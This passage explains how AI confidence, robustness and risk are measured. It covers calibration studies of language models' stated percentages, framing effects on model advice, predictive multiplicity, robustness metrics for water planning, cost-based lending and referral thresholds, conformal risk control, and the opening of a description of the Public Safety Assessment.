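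The critique is strongest for organisations that care about averages. A bank with thousands of loans wants to know its expected losses, and a 9% probability of default is more useful for that than a list of possible outcomes that includes default. A doctor trying to avoid disaster for one patient has more reason to want a set of possible diagnoses, provided its designers considered how harmful each mistake would be. The basic method, which scores each diagnosis as 1 minus its probability, ignores those harms, so it can leave melanoma out of the set.

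### Three ways to get a percentage from a language model

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether an application meets its lending policy, and the model answers "yes". Staff can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. If they have access to the model's token probabilities, they can look up the probability of "yes". They can also ask the same question 20 times and count the answers. If 17 are "yes", the measured confidence is 85%.

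Stated percentages are the easiest measure to obtain and are available from any model, but they are generated text and change with the wording of the request. Token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models. They also apply to words rather than meanings, so two true answers can split the probability between them, as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" did in the Feynman test. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer, and four tokens at 90% each give 66%. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which in this example is 90%.

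Measuring confidence by agreement across samples requires a separate run for each sample, and someone has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. It also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because 20 answers that are all wrong in the same way still show 100% agreement.

### How accurate the stated percentages are

For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. Some need precise arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others ask for facts a model is unlikely to know, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book or the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered each question three times and stated a probability that the answer was right. The table shows some of the results.

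| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

A system that picked one of the four options at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, have the same Brier score, but Gemini was right more often and Claude was better calibrated. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. The human row comes from one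 person with internet access and a minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

Newer models can be almost perfectly calibrated on one task and far off on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, while Llama 4 Maverick's average stated confidence was 87.5% and its accuracy was 58.3%. On a simple chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), stated confidence was about 98% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%.

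Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, also gave models 41 invented finance questions and a folder of documents to search. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy dropped to 79% when the folder also contained irrelevant files. He reports that the models in this test were as confident when wrong as when right. His audit found that some of the paper's conclusions depend on how the grading software treats answers, so readers should be cautious about the exact figures.

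The largest error in stated confidence comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each before the main attempt to solve them. The researchers removed five conjectures with faulty wording and eight that already had solutions, including two whose solutions the model itself had found while preparing the list. For the remaining 87, the stated probabilities averaged 62%, which implied about 54 solutions, but the model found nine, a success rate of 10%.

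The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got with a forecast of 50% every time. Its AUROC was 0.714, so its forecasts had some value for ranking the problems. It solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could use the percentages to choose which problem to try first, but not to estimate how many the model will solve. The ranking result is tentative because the model solved only nine problems, some of them closely related. The model also had to forecast future success, which may be harder than judging an existing answer.

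Small models do worse when simply asked for a percentage. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters then report confidence close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

### Stated percentages, token probabilities and agreement compared

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the confidence percentages that models stated with the token probabilities of the same answers. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations of model and question set. They measured each answer's token probability in several contexts, including one where the model's input was only the question and another where it was the longer request that had produced the answer and also asked for a confidence figure.

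| Source of the figure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original request | 0.308 | 0.757 |

On average, token probabilities were better calibrated than stated percentages, but whether they ranked the answers better depended on the text before the answer. The two token rows have almost the same ECE, although the token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question (15% on average) and too high in all 20 combinations after the original request (73% on average). ECE alone does not show this difference. The effect of context also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

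The evidence on agreement is more limited. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 methods of measuring confidence on 583 medical cases, revealing each patient's information in stages from 1% to 100%. Some methods based on stated confidence did better on two of the three datasets but were markedly weaker than token probabilities and agreement on the third. The researchers also caution that a diagnosis can match everything the patient has said so far and still rest on too little information, because one symptom can fit several diseases.

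Combining sources of confidence may improve calibration. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combines a token-based score with a check on whether the model's judgements stay consistent under different assumptions. This combination had the lowest ECE in nearly all the paper's tests. However, ECE varied widely with the method and dataset, from 0.11 to 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

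*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests another way of combining stated confidence with repeated sampling, which is to average the confidence stated in the samples that gave the most common answer. Special training reduced this measure's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in the training data. On unfamiliar questions, it reduced the error from 0.31 to 0.18, the same level as on familiar questions before the training.

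The way developers train and test these models causes part of the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that the later training that turns them into assistants makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

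They also found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. A bank that wants to know how often a model's "90% sure" answers are correct on its own loan files would have to record the model's percentages, check the answers and calculate the scores itself.

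## How robustness is measured

A bank that has checked its model's percentages against past loans knows how accurate they were for those borrowers. It still has to find out whether the percentages and the model's recommendation remain reliable when something changes.

Suppose the bank resubmits the woman's application for a seven-year loan 100 times with small changes to her age, salary and address, and the default probability stays between 8.5% and 9.5%. The model's output is robust to those changes. But the recommendation to lend also depends on the assumption that unemployment will stay low. If a recession would push the default rate for borrowers like her to 25%, the loan could be a bad choice despite the stable output. Conversely, an estimate that jumps between 4% and 9% is unstable, but the bank would lend at any of those figures under a 10% limit.

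### Noise, attacks and new data

The simplest way to test a model's robustness is to add small errors to the input and count how often the output changes. The woman, whose monthly pay varies between €2,200 and €2,800, passes the first bank's 40% rule if she earns at least €2,625. If all amounts in that range are equally likely, she fails it 71% of the time.

In an attack test, the tester looks for the smallest change that produces a different output, because someone who wants to deceive the system will choose the change deliberately. On the woman's form, that change is an extra €125 a month. For an image classifier, it may be a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice. A model can pass the noise test and fail this one, since random errors may almost never produce the particular change that alters the output.

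To test how a model performs on shifted data, developers hold back cases from a later year, another region or a different group of customers. Suppose the bank fits its model to loans from before 2022 and tests it on loans from 2023. If the model predicts that 8% of borrowers will default and 13% do, it is poorly calibrated for the new loans, although it may still rank the borrowers in the right order. Such a test only covers changes for which there are records, so the bank cannot use it to measure how the model will perform in the next recession.

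A decision rule can turn a small change in a model's estimate into a different recommendation. With a 10% limit on the estimated risk of default, the recommendation changes from "lend" to "refuse" if a salary one tenth lower raises the estimate from 9% to 10.5%. A rise from 5% to 6.5% would not change the recommendation. A bank therefore needs to test how changes in the input affect its recommendations as well as its estimates.

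### The same facts in different words

The wording of a request can change a language model's answer. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and consumer rights. Each decision had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. They described this chance either as a gain ("60% chance of a favorable outcome") or as the equivalent loss (a 40% chance of not getting that outcome), and asked the model to recommend yes, no or uncertain. Switching between the two descriptions changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33%.

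Only 0.63% of cases flipped between yes and no. In 60% of the changes, an "uncertain" under the gain wording became a "no" under the loss wording, and in another 32% a "yes" became "uncertain". A test that counted only flips between yes and no would miss nearly all the changes. The smaller changes matter if an organisation sends uncertain cases to a person and lets software decide the rest, because the wording then affects who gets a human review.

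The researchers ran a smaller test with three models, generating every answer three times to separate the effect of wording from ordinary run-to-run variation. Answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to opposite wordings disagreed in 34.3%. They also tried two remedies. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 22.8%. Writing both probabilities into the prompt reduced it to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary variation. More consistent advice is not necessarily better, and most of the scenarios have no agreed right answer to compare it with.

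Some other kinds of rewording have had much less effect. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether emotional framing could change the decisions of eight models applying fixed rules, such as those of a hospital, lender or school. They measured an effect size (Cohen's *h*) of 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 for similar biases in people. Near an approval rate of 50%, an effect of 0.003 changes the rate by about 0.15 percentage points, and an effect of 0.3 by about 15 points.

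*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in four models' answers to 262 paraphrased questions. One question asks whether to deal first with a watercolour or a healthy dog in a waterproof coat when rain starts to fall on both. The test left out any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, so it doesn't cover careless rewording. By contrast, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports instability across 39,975 decisions in which models received logically equivalent versions of the same ethical scenario with different sentence structures. The average instability score was 0.52, well above the 0.30 that the audit was designed to detect.

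Perhaps tone affects a model's answer less when the model applies a fixed rule than when it must decide, without guidance, whether a 40% chance of failure is acceptable. The four studies used different models and tasks, so they can't confirm this. A supplier's claim that its model is "robust to rewording" means little unless the supplier also states which rewordings and decisions it tested.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

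Testing the second bank's two models separately for noise wouldn't reveal that one gives 9% and the other 14% for the same loan. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" when models are about equally accurate but differ like this, and "predictive multiplicity" for the conflicting predictions.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures of predictive multiplicity. Both compare the model an organisation would normally use with all models of the same type whose error rate is higher by at most a small margin. *Ambiguity* is the share of people who get a different prediction from at least one of these competing models. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the organisation switched to one of them.

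Their smallest example has 100 cases in four groups of 25, which differ in two yes-or-no facts.

| The two facts | True answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | − | − | − | − | + |
| No, yes | + | + | + | − | + |
| Yes, no | + | + | − | + | + |
| Yes, yes | − | + | − | − | − |

Each model is right about 75 of the 100 cases. Any two models disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. For every case, at least one model disagrees with the others, so ambiguity is 100%.

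The researchers then measured both on records of people scored by COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending. Their best linear model for predicting rearrest was wrong about a third of the time. Among linear models at most one percentage point less accurate, one gave a different prediction from the best model for 17% of people, and 44% of people got a conflicting prediction from at least one. This second figure, the ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across eight datasets. Ambiguity can also differ between groups. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, it was 73% for African Americans and 37% for white people.

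These figures are so high partly because rearrest is hard to predict. If two models give different yes-or-no answers about the same person, exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed the two models' total errors. Two models that are each wrong 33% of the time could disagree about up to 66% of people, but two that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree about 10% at most.

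Finding the competing models is difficult. Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models with ordinary statistical software and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. On the same data, an exact search of all linear models within the margin had given 44% and 17%. A bank that compares a few models can therefore show that multiplicity exists but cannot rule it out. Adding a further criterion does not necessarily settle the choice either. When the researchers looked for the models with the most equal accuracy across ethnic groups, 102 were still within one percentage point of the best.

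For models that return probabilities, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts two estimates as conflicting if they differ by at least a chosen amount. The analysts' estimates of 9% and 14% conflict if that amount is five percentage points, but not if it is six. If a system abstained whenever the models conflicted, its abstention rate would equal the ambiguity, so an ambiguity of 44% would mean sending 44% of cases to a person.

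Language models show a related pattern in medicine. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 models and 25 doctors answered 50 clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options, so the models can't be ranked by accuracy. Each model answered every case ten times with random sampling. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. The doctors were much more divided, and in 24 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models also disagreed sharply with one another on some cases, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. A patient who asked one model ten times would probably get the same advice each time, and wouldn't learn that another model or a doctor might recommend the opposite.

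### Three ways to score an option across scenarios

The robustness of a recommendation depends on how well the option would perform under assumptions other than the model's. This is hardest to judge under *deep uncertainty*, when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, which outcomes matter most or how conditions will change. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual calculation. Analysts list the options, choose a measure of performance and calculate how each option performs in a set of scenarios. A robustness metric then reduces each option's results to a single number.

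Suppose a town has three ways to increase its water supply. The table gives the net benefit of each, in millions of euros, in four possible climates.

| | Wet | Mild | Dry | Severe drought | Worst result | Largest regret | Scenarios at 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desalination plant | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** | 50 | 0 of 4 |
| Larger reservoir | 80 | 75 | 65 | 40 | 40 | **20** | 2 of 4 |
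| Stormwater collection | 100 | 90 | 75 | 5 | 5 | 45 | **3 of 4** |

If f(x, s) is the result of option x in scenario s, the three metrics are:

- *Maximin* chooses the option with the best worst result, which means the largest min<sub>s</sub> f(x, s). Here that is the desalination plant.
- *Minimax regret* compares each result with the best that any option would have achieved in the same scenario. The regret is max<sub>x′</sub> f(x′, s) − f(x, s). In a wet climate, the desalination plant has a regret of 50, because stormwater collection would have brought 100. The rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the reservoir.
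- *Starr's domain criterion* chooses the option that meets a set standard in the largest share of scenarios. With a standard of 70, that is stormwater collection.

So the same twelve results support three different recommendations, each of which an analyst could present as "the most robust".

A domain criterion score of three scenarios out of four is easy to misread as a 75% probability of success. Severe drought may be much more or less likely than one in four, and splitting "dry" into two scenarios would change the share. The score also ignores how far an option falls short. Stormwater collection brings only 5 in a severe drought, but it would get the same score if it brought 69.

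An option's regret depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes an emergency pipeline that would bring 95 in a severe drought and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 100, the highest of any option, so the rule would never select it. But adding it to the list raises the reservoir's largest regret from 20 to 55, so the rule now selects the desalination plant, whose largest regret is still 50.

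### The objection to worst cases

Almost every useful action goes badly in some scenario, so a rule based only on the worst case can exclude them all. If we add a fifth scenario to the town's table, in which most residents move away, each project loses money: 80 for the desalination plant, 60 for the reservoir and 10 for stormwater collection. Doing nothing brings zero in every scenario, so maximin now selects it, although it is the worst choice in the other four.

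Maximin is just as sensitive to the scenarios analysts leave out. If they left out the severe drought, the worst results in the original table would be 50, 65 and 75, and maximin would choose stormwater collection, which it had ranked last.

One reply is that minimax regret includes the losses from doing nothing. In the five-scenario version, inaction has a regret of 100 in a wet climate, so the rule selects stormwater collection, whose largest regret is 45. Another reply is that great caution suits some decisions. McPhail and colleagues suggest giving more weight to extreme scenarios when a city might run out of water than when a council wants to restore a stream.

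These replies answer the objection that worst-case reasoning always leads to paralysis, but they don't determine which scenarios belong in the table. Someone has to decide whether a mass departure is plausible enough to include. An overseer who receives only "most robust option: desalination plant" can't question that decision, so the list of scenarios needs to come with the recommendation.

### Robust decision making

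Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed a method that makes the search for damaging scenarios part of the analysis. A conventional analysis first predicts the future and then picks the best option for that prediction. Robust decision making starts with a proposed option and looks for the conditions that would make it fail. For the town, it might go as follows:

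1. *Propose options.* The council starts with stormwater collection and decides that a plan fails if its net benefit is below €70 million.
2. *Run many scenarios.* Analysts simulate the plan under 1,000 combinations of rainfall, population growth and energy prices. They don't treat any of these as a forecast.
3. *Find where the plan fails.* It fails in 180 runs. A search algorithm looks for a simple description of the failures and finds that 150 of them combine a fall in rainfall of at least 20% with population growth above 1% a year. Only 20 successful runs fit that description.
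4. *Revise.* The council keeps the plan but also reserves land for a small desalination plant, which it will build if average rainfall over five years falls by 15%. In a new set of simulations, the revised plan fails in 60 of the 1,000 runs.

The council can repeat the last two steps and put several plans through the same runs to compare their weaknesses. It has to judge whether low rainfall together with fast growth is likely enough to justify the cost of the land, but it doesn't need to assign probabilities to all 1,000 futures. A councillor who thinks such growth is impossible can say so, and the analysts can show which failures disappear without it.

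RAND researchers have used the approach for water planning in southern California and for Israel's natural gas strategy. It is most useful when probabilities are unreliable, many options are available and the system is too complex to reason about without simulation. A bank with good records of thousands of similar loans will usually do better with ordinary probabilities.

The failure counts also depend on the simulation. If the town's model leaves out contamination of the stormwater, none of the 1,000 runs will include that risk. The 18% failure rate depends on both how the analysts chose the runs and how good the plan is. The method does not always lead to a different choice. McPhail and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison by Lempert and Collins in which robust decision making, maximising expected utility and the precautionary principle produced similar results.

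### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before an option becomes unacceptable. The robustness of option x is

α̂(x) = the largest α for which f(x, u) meets the standard at every u within a distance α of the best estimate

where u stands for the uncertain quantity. Suppose the town's best estimate of annual rainfall is 600 mm. Plan A meets the standard between 480 and 720 mm, but floods damage it above that. Plan B meets the standard at any rainfall above 510 mm. Plan A can tolerate an error of 20% in either direction and plan B only 15%, so info-gap theory prefers plan A.

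The main criticism, made by Moshe Sniedovich, is that this test covers only values near an estimate that may be badly wrong. If rainfall could plausibly be from 400 to 1,200 mm, plan A meets the standard over 30% of that range and plan B over 86%. The info-gap score leaves out how well plan B does in much wetter conditions because plan B has already failed at 510 mm. Sniedovich also argues that the theory is a version of maximin, since an option must pass in the worst case within each distance of the estimate.

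Ben-Haim replies that a full worst-case analysis isn't possible when the uncertainty has no known limit, because the worst case could then be arbitrarily bad. Info-gap theory instead measures how wrong an estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. Its defenders add that planners have to start from their best estimate anyway, and that it helps to know how much error they can tolerate.

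The defence is reasonable if the estimate is fairly good, as it might be for next year's water demand. It is weaker for rainfall in 70 years' time, although the theory was meant for such severe uncertainty. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap theory out of their comparison because it is local in this way. They also object that it widens the uncertainty at the same rate for every factor, including ones as different as rainfall and population.

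### Why robustness metrics rank options differently

According to McPhail and colleagues, robustness metrics differ in three steps of the calculation. The first step keeps each result as it is, converts it into a regret or records only whether it meets a standard. The second selects the scenarios to use, from only the worst to all of them. The third combines the results, for example by averaging them or measuring how much they vary.

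The researchers compared ten metrics on three water-management problems: water supply in Adelaide, control of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on the Waas, an imaginary river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta. For each pair of metrics, they calculated how often both ranked two options in the same order. The table shows three of the pairs. Maximax scores an option by its best result, and "undesirable deviations" adds up how far an option's poorer results fall below its median.

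| Problem | Options | Scenarios | Maximin and minimax regret | Maximin and maximax | Minimax regret and undesirable deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, water supply | 72 | 125 | 46% | 49% | 63% |
| Como, flooding | 19 | 28 | 98% | 49% | 97% |
| Como, irrigation | 19 | 28 | 90% | 68% | 6% |
| Waas, flood damage | 11 | 3,000 | 98% | 95% | 87% |
| Waas, casualties | 11 | 3,000 | 89% | 82% | 89% |

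Maximin and minimax regret nearly always agreed except in Adelaide. There, many options had a reliability of 0% in their worst scenario, meaning that supply failed to meet demand in every year. Maximin ranked all of these as equal, so it gave planners no help in choosing among them, while minimax regret could still separate them by their results in other scenarios. Much of the disagreement therefore came from ties under maximin rather than from opposite rankings.

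The 6% for irrigation at Lake Como is a true reversal, since the two metrics rank almost every pair of options in the opposite order. They use different baselines. An option that supplies little water in every scenario scores well on undesirable deviations because none of its results are poor relative to its own median, but it has a large regret if other options would have supplied much more.

The third step had the most influence across all the problems. Metrics that take an average or a single value mostly agreed with one another but often disagreed with metrics that describe the shape of the results, such as how lopsided or peaked they are. Agreement also depends on the options being compared. Maximin, the average and minimax regret will not rank an option below one that it outperforms in every scenario, so the choice among these three metrics matters little in that case.

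The researchers recommend choosing a metric to fit the decision. A standard suits a city that must not run out of water, and regret suits one that worries about paying for infrastructure it may never need. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt compared five metrics on a policy for Europe's energy transition in *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016) and advised analysts to use several. They found it especially useful to report average performance and spread separately. In the town's original table, the reservoir and stormwater collection have similar averages, 65 and 67.5, but the reservoir's results range from 40 to 80 and stormwater collection's from 5 to 100.

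## How risk is measured

The second bank's software gives a 12% "risk" of default on the loan the woman asked for. Lenders, doctors and courts often use the word to mean the probability that something bad will happen. The 12% leaves out the other part of risk, the size of the loss. A default in the first year might cost the bank €15,000 and one in the last year only €1,000.

The word "risk" also has a legal use. The European Union's AI Act classes most software that assesses people's creditworthiness as "high-risk" because of its purpose. The label applies whether an applicant's probability of default is 1% or 40%.

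### From a probability to a recommendation

A bank can turn a probability into a recommendation by comparing the expected loss of each action, which is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The bank can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is refusing someone who would have repaid, and a miss is lending to someone who defaults. Let p be the probability of default, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, then:

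Expected loss from refusing = (1 − p) × F

Expected loss from lending = p × M

The bank should refuse when lending has the larger expected loss, so when p × M > (1 − p) × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and the rule becomes:

Refuse if p > F / (F + M)

Two lenders can use the same perfectly calibrated model and get different recommendations for the same applicant. If a miss (lending to someone who defaults) costs the first lender nine times as much as a false alarm (refusing someone who would have repaid), its threshold for refusal is a default probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two errors cost the second lender the same, its threshold is 50%. For an applicant with a 30% probability of default, the first lender's expected loss is 2.7 times the cost of a false alarm if it lends and 0.7 times if it refuses, so the software recommends refusal. The second lender's figures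 are 0.3 and 0.7, so the software recommends the loan.

The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is and on whose losses count, so more data about borrowers won't determine it. With the earlier figures of €2,000 earned on a good loan and €10,000 lost on a default, the bank's threshold would be 17%, and it would lend to the woman at 12%. Its actual limit of 10% would be right if it lost €18,000 on a default. If the bank used the earlier figures but also counted €3,000 of harm to each good customer it turns away, the threshold would rise from 17% to 33%.

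A loan officer who sees only "No" can't tell whether the model estimated that the applicant's risk of default was high or the bank set a strict limit. If he sees "12% risk of default, limit 10%", he can accept the estimate and still question the limit. His manager can then ask who set the limit and what losses they had in mind.

### What an average leaves out

Two options can have the same expected loss and very different consequences. For example, a bank might compare two loan portfolios across 100 equally likely futures. The borrowers in portfolio A work in many trades, while those in portfolio B all work at one factory, which might close.

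| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | €0.5 million in 50 futures, €1.5 million in 50 | €0.25 million in 96 futures, €19 million in 4 |
| Average loss | €1 million | €1 million |
| Variance (in squared millions) | 0.25 | 13.5 |
| Value at risk, 95% | €1.5 million | €0.25 million |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% | €1.5 million | €15.25 million |

*Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. It is higher for B, whose losses are much more spread out, but a surprisingly good year raises it just as a surprisingly bad one does.

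*Value at risk* at 95% is the smallest amount that losses do not exceed in at least 95% of futures. By this measure B looks six times safer than A, because its four disastrous futures fall outside the 95%. At 99%, B's value at risk rises to €19 million and A looks safer, so the level a bank chooses determines which portfolio looks safer.

*Conditional value at risk* at 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of futures. For B, those are the four closures and one ordinary future, so the figure is (4 × 19 + 0.25)/5 = 15.25. This measure includes the closures, but it is hard to estimate. In 20 years of records, the worst 5% is a single year, so the estimate depends mostly on the analysts' assumptions about years they haven't seen.

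### Value at risk and prediction sets

The proof by Kiyani and colleagues that links prediction sets to cautious choice is about value at risk, measured in benefits instead of losses. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* they also tested the idea on chest X-rays, with a table that scores four actions from 0 to 10 for each of four conditions. Two of its rows are:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
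|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

If a model gives a patient an 80% probability of being normal and a 20% probability of having COVID-19, "no action" has the best average score, 8 compared with 4.8 for more tests. A prediction set for this patient would contain both conditions. Within that set, the worst score is 0 for no action and 4 for more tests, so the cautious rule, which selects the option with the highest worst score, selects more tests.

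In the experiment, a program that always chose the option with the best average score chose no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. The cautious method cut this to below 10% when the researchers allowed its sets to miss the true condition 2% of the time, and the average score fell by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations, the share of disliked films that the program recommended fell by 75% with the cautious method, but the average score also fell by 15%.

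Someone who prefers averages could reply that the table's scores are wrong, and that leaving COVID-19 untreated should score far below 0 if it is a disaster. With any score below −16, the average for the example patient would also favour more tests. This reply is sound if people can put numbers on disasters, but they often can't, which is the main reason a probability guarantee is attractive. Like value at risk, however, the guarantee doesn't account for severity, so a condition with a probability of 1% can fall outside a 98% set however deadly it is.

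### When to refer a case to a person

Software can also pass a case to a person. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a system that names the most probable answer should do this. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a referral a loss of 0.3, giving an answer with a probability of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.4, so the system should refer the case. At 0.8 the expected loss is 0.2, so the system should answer. The two losses are equal at 0.7, so the system refers any case whose top probability is below that. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a more general form of Chow's rule, in which the loss from referral can differ from case to case.

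Whether the system refers a case depends on how the designer divides up the possible outcomes. The woman's most probable outcome is repaying on time, at 66%, so the system refers her. If the designer merges on-time and late repayment into "repays", the top probability is 88%, and the system does not refer her.

Chow's rule in this form treats all errors as equally bad. A bank's errors differ in cost, but the same reasoning gives a range of default probabilities for which referral is the best choice. Suppose a wrong refusal costs €2,000, a default €18,000 and a referral €1,600. Lending has a higher expected cost than referral if the probability of default is above 8.9%, and refusing has a higher one if it is below 20%. The software should therefore refer everyone between those two figures, including the woman. The €1,600 has to include the expected cost of the officer's mistakes as well as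 his time. If the bank counted only half an hour of his salary, the software would refer nearly every case to him.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) partly answers this objection. With two possible answers and a referral cost of 0.2, the system only needs to determine whether the top probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Small errors therefore matter only near the threshold, but an overconfident model that assigns 95% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time will still keep cases it should refer.

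### Setting a limit on average loss

The conformal sets for skin conditions limited how often the true condition was missing, and every omission counted the same. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to limit the average of a user-defined loss.

The program lists every condition whose probability is above a cutoff. Some photographs show more than one condition, so a clinic might define the loss as the share of a patient's true conditions missing from the list. The clinic wants an average loss of at most 10%.

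1. Developers take 99 photographs with known diagnoses and calculate the loss on each one at various cutoffs. If a patient has eczema and ringworm and the list contains only eczema, the loss is 0.5.
2. At each cutoff they add up the 99 losses, add 1 for the worst that could happen with the next patient, and divide by 100.
3. They choose the highest cutoff at which the result is no more than 0.10. The 99 losses can therefore total 9 at most. If they total 14 at a cutoff of 20%, 9.5 at 10% and 8.5 at 8%, the developers choose 8%.

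*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives the general condition as

(n/(n + 1)) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration cases, λ is the setting (a higher λ means more caution), R(λ) is the average loss on those cases, B is the largest possible loss and α is the target. The method picks the smallest λ that meets the condition. As with ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee applies to the average over patients and holds only if new patients resemble those in the calibration cases.

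The clinic could count a missed melanoma as a loss of 1 and a missed case of eczema as 0.05, which would fix one fault of the basic sets. It would also have to lower its limit on the average loss. If one patient in 100 has melanoma, missing every case would add only 0.01 to the average loss, well within a limit of 0.10.

The method also requires that more caution never increases the loss. The example meets this requirement because a longer list can't leave out more true conditions. But if the clinic also counts the harm of unnecessary biopsies, a longer list can increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the average loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum possible loss. Developers can restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this helps little unless the loss nearly always falls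 as caution increases.

Two papers from 2026 try to extend the method to more problems. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* shows that the original proof depends on stability, meaning roughly that one extra case hardly affects the result, so other stable procedures can have a similar guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* applies the idea to systems that choose actions. Many losses in that setting have no cutoff to adjust, so it adjusts how the system chooses actions instead.

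### The Public Safety Assessment

American courts have used risk scores for decisions about people awaiting trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013, and dozens of jurisdictions now give its scores to judges. The PSA uses nine factors, which cover a person's age, current charge and criminal history but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. The scores don't correspond to fixed probabilities.

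A matrix then converts the scores into a recommendation. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the matrix has five levels. Someone with a missed-court score of 1 is always at level 1, and someone with a score of 6 is always at level 5. For a missed-court score of 2, the level ranges from 1 to 4, depending on the new-crime score. The violence flag adds one level.

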